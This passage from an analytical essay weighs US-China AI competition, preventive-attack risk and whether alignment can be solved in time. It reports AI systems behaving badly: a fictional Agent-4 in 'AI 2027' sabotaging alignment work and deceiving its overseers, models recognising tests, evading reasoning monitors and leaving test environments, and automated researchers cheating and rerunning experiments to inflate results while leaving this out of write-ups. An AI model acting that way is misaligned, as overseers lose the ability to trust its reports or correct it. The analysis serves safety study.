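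This evidence is good reason to doubt that American writers invented the rivalry. It is less relevant to the risk of preventive attack, because an army can buy AI for drones and logistics without believing that superintelligence will decide the fate of nations. According to Burdette and Demelash's research, that belief is what makes an attack tempting. Clark concludes in Import AI that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could increase the danger of war, even though keeping them ignorant seems absurd.

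### What Beijing appears to believe

The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that Chinese leaders take advanced AI seriously but do not organize their policy around a race to superintelligence. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) found that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but was not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one. The "AI Plus" plan that China's State Council published in August 2025 is mainly about spreading AI through industry, science and public services.

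At the September 2026 summit, Xi called for human control of AI. China's complaint about American policy around that time was that chip controls constrain its companies (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). In its official account of the talks, China referred to jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). When Trump began calling the technology "super intelligence", China's foreign ministry replied politely that it "attaches importance" to his choice of term (CNA, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, 2026). None of these statements describes American AI as a threat to China's survival.

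Chinese diplomats at a summit would be unlikely to say that they feared an American lead in AI, even if the army did. The best sign of concern among Chinese strategists is an older idea called "asymmetric strategic stability", for which Katzke and Futerman cite studies from 2022 and 2023. It holds that China's smaller nuclear arsenal is enough as long as both countries remain vulnerable to attack. Strategists who think this way would object to any technology that made the United States invulnerable. But the idea concerns nuclear forces and doesn't show that they expect AI to be that technology.

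China's behavior is also consistent with this. Its companies have worked around the chip controls and copied American models, while its government has asked for talks and looser controls. A country behaves this way when it thinks it can catch up or live with second place, so the risk of a Chinese attack on American data centers is probably low for now.

Chinese leaders' present calm could end if American AI suddenly pulled ahead, or if it helped the United States find Chinese submarines. Supporters of a government project cannot rely on that calm, because their case assumes that China will recognize the importance of superintelligence and make an extraordinary effort to build it. If they are right, they should also expect China to consider stopping the American project by force.

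### A promise from a country that may lose control

Aschenbrenner hopes to prevent a desperate attack by offering China security and a share of the benefits once the United States has clearly won. For this to work, Chinese leaders must expect the offer while they can still attack. They must also believe that the United States will be willing to keep its promise and will control its superintelligence well enough to do so.

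If they trust the American government completely but see a 30% chance that it will lose control of the system, waiting carries a 30% risk of disaster. By the earlier formula, with an 80% chance of stopping the project, an attack would be the safer choice if the chance of all-out war were below about 26%. If they are instead certain that the United States will control the system but see only a 50% chance that the government will keep its promise, the risk from waiting rises to 50%, and attacking looks safer if the chance of war is below 44%.

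Solving alignment would therefore remove one reason for an attack but not the other. It would reassure China only if Chinese experts could check the result. For that, the United States might have to reveal how its most advanced systems work, which Aschenbrenner's project would try hardest to keep from them.

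## Does a lead buy time for safety work?

Supporters of a democratic lead accept some risk of conflict with China partly because they expect the lead to provide time for alignment work. It can provide enough time only if it lasts at least as long as the extra work takes and the leader is willing to let its lead shrink while doing that work.

### How long a lead has to be

Let *T* be the extra time that alignment needs beyond the fastest possible schedule, and let *L* be the lead. A country can finish the work without falling behind if:

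*T* ≤ *L*

Nobody knows *T*, but it could easily be several times longer or shorter than anyone's best guess. A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, describes that kind of uncertainty. Suppose the logarithm of *T* has a standard deviation of 1. If the median is six months, there is then about a two-in-three chance that *T* lies between 2 and 16 months. The chance that a lead is long enough is:

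P(*T* ≤ *L*) = Φ(ln(*L* / median))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The results for an easier and a harder alignment problem are:

| Lead | Median of 6 months | Median of 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 14% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 76% | 14% |
| 24 months | 92% | 34% |

The medians and the spread are assumptions, so these numbers only illustrate how the value of a lead depends on how hard alignment is. With a median of six months, lengthening the lead from two months to a year raises the chance of success by 62 percentage points. With a median of three years, the same ten months add about 13 points, and even a two-year lead, which Aschenbrenner calls healthy, is too short two times out of three. A long lead would also matter little if alignment were very easy, because with a median of two weeks, two months would be enough 92% of the time.

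The calculation is optimistic about the leader's chances because it assumes that the leader will spend its whole lead on alignment and accept finishing level with its rival. A country that wanted to finish six months ahead could spend only half of a 12-month lead on alignment, and its chance in the easier case would fall from 76% to 50%. The calculation also assumes that researchers can tell when they have finished. If their tests gave misleading results, they might stop too early, even with months left.

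### What a leader does when others are close

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is a game-theory analysis of how many precautions a leader would take. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

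A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, it scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would also be roughly its expected score. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking doesn't pay as long as:

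*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ / *e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the level of enmity. A lead of 1 equals the speed a team would gain by dropping every precaution. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles safety to 0.6 and cuts the risk to 40%.

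The paper's formulas also give the average risk before anyone knows who will lead. If capability ranges from 0 to 1, the results are:

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any team's capability | Risk if all teams know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always increases the risk, and adding teams usually does. The race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, because a leader who can see a rival close behind will cut precautions to stay ahead. When each team knows only its own capability, the risk can be higher or lower than when every team knows every team's capability, depending on the enmity and on how much capability matters.

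The model gives some support to the idea that a lead buys safety, because a leader with a larger lead takes more precautions. It also shows a problem with the argument for racing. Someone who believes that a Chinese victory would mean permanent dictatorship is setting *e*, the enmity between competitors, close to 1, and a government that shares this belief will take fewer precautions for any given lead.

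The result about information seems to count against inspections, which an arms agreement would need. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make trust harder to build, and that teams able to coordinate might agree to take more precautions than they otherwise would. A larger limitation is that the model assumes any team can make its AI completely safe by giving up enough speed. If alignment depends on discoveries that nobody has made, a team that slows down might still build an unsafe AI.

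### The choice in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, describes a leader facing this decision. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, which has narrowed the gap partly by stealing the weights of an earlier OpenBrain model. OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, does most of the company's research. Its overseers find that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if the system had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception. This evidence falls short of proof, and a pause could give China the lead.

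The scenario then has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing and the government deploys the company's AI throughout the armed forces. The AI has been deceiving everyone, and once it has enough robots it kills all humans with a biological weapon.

In the other ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain eventually shuts off Agent-4 and trains Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can see what it is planning. By January 2028, about three months after the vote, researchers have used Safer-1 to develop an aligned successor.

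Three months is longer than the two-month lead, and by December DeepCent has caught up. The United States recovers because the president has forced the other American laboratories to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, compared with China's 10%. The same pressure returns in April, when OpenBrain builds a superintelligence and some of its researchers beg for more time to check it. OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is still close behind.

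A scenario cannot show what real leaders would do, and this one ends well partly because alignment takes only three months. In the earlier calculation, the chance that alignment takes three months or less is 24% if the median time is six months, and under 1% if the median is three years. The scenario's writers prefer the decision to slow down but do not recommend either ending as a plan.

In July 2026 they published an essay with a quite different proposal, a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). According to SmarterX, the essay also considers other plans, including "burn the lead with strong safety regulation", which is close to what supporters of a democratic lead say they would do.

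### The gap between American and Chinese models

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

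The gap seemed to close in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of web programming. On Moonshot's own choice of 35 benchmarks, it did better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

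Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, the best American models took full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 never did. A country that relied on the web programming result would badly underestimate its lead in a skill with military uses.

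By early December, American models had pulled ahead again on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on why they had regained the lead, reported a score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model. The firm had revised the index in late October, adding harder research and engineering tasks and more unpublished questions. The revision alone moved one Kimi model down several places, so scores before and after it are not comparable. But Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) found that the gap had grown from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, which looks like a real change.

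Other measures gave almost the opposite impression. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% in Stanford's annual AI Index. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. These percentages cannot be converted directly into months, because two models can score within a few points of each other on an easy test even if one cannot do the hardest work the other can.

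Estimates in months are more useful for judging how long a country could pause, and most fall between four and nine months. That is shorter than the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic wants by 2028. All of these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, but *AI 2027* points out that the public is months behind what the laboratories have internally. The lead that matters most is the one between the systems doing each side's research, so it could be longer or shorter than any published figure.

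### How Chinese companies keep up

Some of China's progress comes from its own researchers, who have made training and running models much cheaper, and some comes from American technology. Chinese companies use smuggled chips and data centers rented abroad to get more computing power for their own experiments. They also get the results of American experiments through distillation and theft.

Anthropic describes large-scale distillation, in which Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. A former ByteDance researcher called it a shortcut that saves a company from building its own supply of training data. Chinese laboratories also use American models to assist their research. Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to limit copying too, because a company needs enough computing power to train on the answers it collects.

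Some of these methods may be getting harder to use. Ahmed (2026) reported in November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. 祁 thinks the more important change may be that AI now helps build its successors, which favors whoever has the best models and the most computing power. According to Huxiu, Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1%.

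Copying helps a rival less during a pause than during a race, because a rival can copy only what exists. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and needs another six months to build superintelligence. Chinese companies might reach the current American level in seven months by copying, but need 12 more months to build superintelligence, because they have less computing power and would have nothing left to copy. They would then finish in 19 months, so the United States could pause for 13 months without falling behind, almost twice its measured lead.

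By contrast, theft of the leader's own weights could erase the whole lead in a day. If the stolen model could do AI research, it would also help the thief with the last stretch of development. A government that planned to use its lead for alignment work would therefore need good security before it paused, since a pause gives spies more time to steal what is still the world's best model.

### When the nearest rival is American

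A seven-month lead over China does not give an American company seven months for safety work if another American company is close behind. On the Artificial Analysis index in early December, OpenAI's and Google's best models each scored 62, three points behind Anthropic's and 15 ahead of China's. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* assumed one dominant American company. In its early 2026 scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the leader has two American competitors only one month behind.

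If each company decides alone, the leader can spend only one month on alignment work before it falls behind. If that work takes a median of six months, one month is enough about 4% of the time, compared with 56% for the seven-month lead over China. There may be less enmity between the companies than between the two governments, which would make a leader more careful. But each company can see from published rankings how close the others are, and in *Racing to the Precipice* a very small lead allows full precautions only if the enmity is just as small.

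Supporters of a democratic lead have two answers. Aschenbrenner would merge the laboratories, and Armstrong and colleagues agree that merging teams usually reduces the danger. In their model, going from five teams to two at full enmity lowers the risk from 83% to 67% when everyone knows every team's capability. Two teams would still be racing, but the merged American team would probably have a larger lead, which the formula leaves out. Amodei would keep the companies separate and have them slow down together, by agreement or by law. The AI Futures Project also published tentative proposals for American regulation in an August 2026 post and a plan in November to slow progress by reallocating computing power.

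Both answers require the government to act before the lead is gone. As of December 2026, there was no merger and no binding limit on speed, so a company that wanted to use the American lead for safety work had to persuade its competitors to join it.

China has the same difficulty, but with more companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens in China. That number makes it hard to stop the Chinese effort by holding back any one company. It would also make a Chinese slowdown harder to arrange, unless Beijing concentrated the work in one place, as it does in *AI 2027*.

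### Whether seeking a lead uses up the time

A country can lengthen its lead by moving faster or by slowing its rival. Moving faster also brings superintelligence closer, which leaves every country less time for alignment research.

Suppose that without a race, superintelligence would be possible in six years and the leader would be six months ahead. With a race, it would be possible in three years and the leader would be 18 months ahead. The race would lengthen the lead by a year, but researchers would have 54 months before the rival caught up instead of 78. Some of the extra lead would also disappear if Chinese companies copied the better American models.

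Supporters can reply that later months are more useful for safety work than earlier ones. Amodei thinks researchers would have learned little from a pause in 2023 because the models were too weak, and Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to do a year's work in days. In this example, racing gives up 36 early months to gain 12 late ones, so it helps safety work if a late month is more than three times as useful as an early one. That is much easier to believe if people can trust AI systems to do alignment research.

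The reply also assumes that a slower schedule would add time only early on. Progress could slow later, once models were capable enough to be useful for alignment, as the AI Futures Project proposes. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote both essays, told Axios that developing superintelligence should take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year."

Export controls avoid much of this problem, because they can slow China without making American companies go faster. But they may also push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Anthropic sees little evidence that this industry will challenge the American lead, and notes that China was investing heavily in it years before the controls.

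Supporters also argue that giving up the lead would be worse, because a close race pushes companies to skip precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* supports this, concluding that a leader with no lead would take no precautions. This is a strong argument against letting China catch up while the race continues. It is a weaker argument against a verified agreement, which would let both countries take precautions that neither could take in a race without the risk of falling behind.

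There may be little time left to lengthen the lead. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast of the intelligence explosion back to 2027. If that is right, the United States will probably enter it with about the same lead it has had since 2023. A seven-month lead would be long enough to solve alignment 56% of the time if the median time needed is six months, and 5% of the time if it is three years.

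## Is alignment likely to be solved in time?

Whether seven months would be enough depends on how much alignment work remains and on when researchers have to finish it. "In time" means before anyone builds an AI system whose failure people could not reverse. Until then, a failure may be harmful or even deadly, but developers can still correct it.

A superintelligence that could defeat every army would clearly be such a system, but the deadline may come earlier. In Aschenbrenner's two-stage plan, people align the first very capable systems, which then work out how to align their successors. A first-stage system could do permanent damage even if it were far too weak to take over anything. If developers let it design the next model's training and could not check its work, it could pass a hidden goal to a successor strong enough to act on it. People therefore have to complete the first stage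 before they depend on alignment research they cannot judge.

### Why the risk from current models is low

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that the models it had by July 15 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It thinks these models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything they do. If a model misbehaves only in particular situations, Anthropic expects monitoring and other safeguards to prevent a catastrophe. It rates the safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to work against a hidden misalignment that affects everything, so its conclusion depends heavily on the belief that no such misalignment exists. Anthropic rates the overall risk as low, having rated it very low in its February report.

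METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

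The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. Still, their reason for agreeing matters more to the sixth premise than the agreement itself. A low risk in July 2026 is not evidence that alignment methods work, because a badly aligned model would also pose little risk if it were too weak to do much harm. Safety that depends on weakness also disappears as models improve, and developers would then need evidence about alignment to replace it.

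METR had reached a similar verdict in May (METR, 2026). It agreed with Anthropic that an earlier model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Part of that evidence was a staff survey with too few responses, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed mainly because its own later tests had shown that the model could not do the work.

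Developers can also overlook misbehavior for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models left the test environment and entered outside systems in four tests, and that Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of these incidents.

### Models that recognize a test

In November 2026, OpenAI reported mixed alignment results for GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

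Results like these support the view that developers can find a harmful behavior, measure it and make it rarer. They are less reassuring about how risk will change as models advance. A more capable model can do more harm each time it misbehaves, so its alignment scores have to improve just to keep the risk the same.

Another problem is that a model may behave well because it recognizes the test. According to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated. Anthropic lists the same problem among the limitations of its risk report, and METR (2026) raised it about Claude Opus 4.6 in March.

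A simple calculation shows how much this weakens a good result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that the tests would expose such a goal 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance falls to:

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1%

Now suppose that a model with a hidden goal recognizes 70% of these tests and behaves perfectly in them. The tests would then expose it only 27% of the time, and a pass would leave the chance at:

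(0.1 × 0.73) / (0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9) = 7.5%

The developers would see the same clean result in both cases. To tell the cases apart, they would need to know how often the model recognized a test, and experts disagree about that even for models they have studied closely. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both found that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum (2026) reports that the two could not agree whether better training or awareness of the tests was responsible.

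The card for GPT-6.2 Astra also reports that in some tests the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These tests measure ability, so they do not show whether the model would try this in ordinary use. But Aschenbrenner counted on readable reasoning as one of the main protections in the first stage, and expected it to last at least until the first AGIs. If models learn to evade these monitors while people are still aligning them, developers will have to rely more on interpretability, which may not be ready.

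### The weak-to-strong experiment of 2023

In the second stage, each generation of AI would help supervise a more capable one. OpenAI's Superalignment team tested a small version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., December 2023), using a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superintelligence. The team could measure how well the supervision worked because people already knew the right answers.

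The team first trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, on questions with correct answers. This supervisor then answered a new set of questions and got many of them wrong. The team trained GPT-4 on those flawed answers, and trained another copy of GPT-4 on the correct ones to find the best score it could reach. The result was the share of the gap that the student closed:

*Gap recovered* = (student − supervisor) / (best score − supervisor)

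If the supervisor scores 60% and the best possible score is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would also score 60% and recover none of it.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. When the team changed the training so that GPT-4 could keep its own answer when confident, it recovered nearly 80%. But in chess puzzles, the weakest supervisors produced students hardly better than themselves. When predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer, GPT-4 recovered only about 10% of the gap. This task is the most relevant to alignment, because RLHF depends on a model that predicts people's preferences.

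The experiment showed that a strong model can do better than a weak supervisor, which Aschenbrenner reasonably found encouraging, but it could not show that the same would happen with superintelligence. GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could already do these tasks, so training only had to bring out knowledge it had. No such text exists for abilities that no human has. A superhuman model might also be very good at predicting human mistakes, having read so many of them, and might learn to repeat them. Finally, GPT-4 had no reason to deceive its supervisor, so the experiment tested only whether a model would learn its supervisor's honest mistakes.

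### AI systems as alignment researchers

By 2026, AI systems were working on this problem. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways for a weak model to train a strong one. Two human researchers had spent a week trying the best known methods on a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the performance gap. After five more days, the copies of Claude had recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

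This is the best evidence so far that AI could speed up alignment research, but the new methods transferred unevenly to other tasks and models. The best one recovered 47% of the gap on coding problems that Claude had not worked on. When Anthropic tried a method on one of its production models, it found no significant improvement. Some copies of Claude also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer instead of learning from the weak one.

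Claude could make such quick progress because the researchers had defined success by a single number that a computer could calculate. Much alignment research has no such number. For example, nobody can score a method for making a superintelligence honest by checking the superintelligence's answers, because people would not know which answers were right.

A similar pattern appeared in August, when Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026) reported that Claude had repaired every failure in the set but tried to cheat 2.4% of the time. That rate is low enough for people to catch most of the cheating if they check the work. The cheating would matter more in the second stage, when people could not check everything. If each task carried an independent 2.4% chance of cheating, a project of 100 tasks would have a 91% chance of including at least one attempt.

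Open-ended research is harder still. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two trials in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew they were grading a machine's work on their own question. But the agents failed at the part of the work that an automated alignment researcher would most need to do well.

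In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarized a more controlled test by Epoch AI. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method, and compared their results with SDPO, a method people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI system had seen it. Each had 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and no internet access.

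On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the two methods over similar training times and excluded improvements that fell outside the rules, the figure dropped to 15%. Sol seemed to have achieved even that by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not really improve performance. Two newer models, which had probably learned about SDPO in training, also failed to match it, so part of the difficulty was carrying out an idea rather than coming up with it.

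Both systems also made their results look better than they were. When they could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest scores. Their records show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model partway through training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

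Epoch's staff caught the problem because they could compare against a known method and check every result. Alignment researchers would often be unable to do either. If an AI's report exaggerated how well a new oversight method worked, developers might train a successor they could not control. This could happen even if the AI had no hidden goal and had only learned that good results earn high scores.

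The test covers one invention in one field, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. If AI cannot yet invent new training methods, the intelligence explosion is further away and people have more time to solve alignment, but AI also cannot do the alignment research that the second stage depends on. Aschenbrenner's plan would be in most trouble if AI automated capability research before alignment research, which he fears himself. The evidence so far makes this quite plausible, because AI systems do best on problems with a clear score.

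### How quickly models are improving

One of the clearest scores in capability research is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it to be an assistant. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words.

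In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same piece of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

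If this pace continues, each new model will be further beyond the last one that people managed to test and align. The pace does not mean that models are becoming seven times as useful, or that superintelligence will come seven times sooner. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the same measure shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Models improved a great deal in that period, but mostly through later stages of training, which pretraining loss does not capture. The sample of code was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the sharp bend might come from the way OpenAI measured the loss.

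Two broader indices of capability do not show the same jump and have stayed on trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the difference to how much each model gains from writing longer outputs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills used in AI research are becoming harder to measure.

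The cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size, because if AI is already speeding up the work, the time left for alignment could shrink quickly. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers the less alarming explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and used its existing computing power for several larger runs. This would produce a steep but temporary drop. gw does not claim to know that this explanation is true, but argues that other explanations should have to improve on it.

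*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger began in 2024, makes a similar argument about an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If Anthropic only adopted the same technique later, its speedup is not evidence that AI has begun to improve itself.

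METR examined Anthropic more closely but could not settle the question. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that these models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it might help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

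Senior scientists at the leading laboratories think this uncertainty calls for limits on AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they had reached set milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, doubts that loss is a good basis for such limits. But he writes that "given our uncertainties about alignment" people must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, even though Anthropic would have much to gain from saying that alignment was nearly solved.

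### Why optimists expect alignment to keep up

Optimists think alignment methods have worked better on language models than early theorists expected. Those theorists imagined an AI that pursued one goal ruthlessly and went from below human intelligence to far above it almost at once. Language models have instead improved over years, and they learned from human writing, from which they picked up a detailed concept of good behavior that training can draw on. Interpretability tools have also detected deception in models that researchers trained to deceive.

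In an online debate among alignment researchers, one optimist made an argument that resembles a proof by induction. If the current model is aligned, it can help people align the next one, which is only slightly more capable. The next model is also weaker than its supervisor for most of its training, so developers can give it good values early and preserve them as it grows. Developers would learn from mistakes along the way, as engineers learn from a bridge collapse how to build the next bridge.

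An Anthropic researcher replied that this was the main hope and had a reasonable chance of working, but that people had not yet faced the hard part. Current misaligned models are easy to recognize because their behavior is crude. More capable models might be misaligned in ways that people could not verify. The researcher most feared that a misaligned model would sabotage safety research and align its successor with itself. It would never need to attempt a takeover, so there would be no visible failure to learn from. Reading the model's reasoning might not help either, because reversing the result of an experiment takes very little thought. The researcher also said that Anthropic still relied extensively on people to catch alignment problems.

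The two sides also disagreed about whether the gap between successive generations was growing. The researcher thought it was, because the length of tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially. Another participant answered that this depends on the scale, since exponential growth looks steady on a logarithmic scale, and an index of benchmark scores has risen in roughly a straight line. The induction depends on how reliably one model can find deliberate flaws in the work of a better one, which neither measure captures. The 2023 and 2026 experiments tested weak teachers, but not against students that were trying to fool them.

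### Pessimists and the first irreversible failure

Pessimists believe that success in aligning correctable systems may be weak evidence about the first system that people cannot correct. That system might have good reason to behave well until it no longer had to, and developers would not get a second attempt. The argument is hard to refute with experiments, because any experiment that people survive and learn from must involve a system they could still correct. This is also a weakness, because a theory that no test result could count against gives developers no way to tell when they have made progress. Optimists can fairly ask what evidence its supporters would accept.

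A more recent and specific warning came in November 2026, when Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (reported in Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The cheating in Epoch's test is a mild example of this. His forecast is an expert's judgment rather than a measurement, but it deserves weight because the whole first stage builds on the method he helped create. The forecast also puts the danger within the period when Aschenbrenner expects the government project to do its work.

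Some people think alignment is hard but ordinary work that researchers could finish with enough effort. An estimate from early 2026 puts the work at 10 to 20% done, based on a comparison with two older projects in person-years, or years of full-time work by one person. Making steam engines reasonably safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of the Apollo moon program took about 3.5 million. Alignment researchers have done between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years so far, with a middle estimate of about 10,000. The problem looks harder than making steam engines safe but probably easier than Apollo.

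If the 10,000 person-years done so far are 10 to 20% of the work, the total is 50,000 to 100,000, and 40,000 to 90,000 remain. If the field now does 3,000 person-years of work a year and grows by 30% annually, it would need about six to nine more years to finish. That would be too late if superintelligence arrives by 2030, and the source of the estimate also concluded that alignment was not on track to be finished in time. If AI systems did half of the remaining work, people would need roughly four to six and a half years to do the rest. Whether alignment is solved in time therefore depends a good deal on how much of the research people can safely hand over to AI.

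These figures are rough, because the writer got most of the person-year counts by asking AI models for estimates, and the models disagreed. One reader objected that a researcher today gets far more done in a year than an engineer did in 1850. The writer answered that the 10% figure came mostly from progress in the last five years, so it is more a judgment about the field than a result of the comparison. And if alignment needs an idea that nobody has had yet, as some pessimists believe, person-year counts are of little use for predicting when someone will have it.

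### How much confidence a race requires

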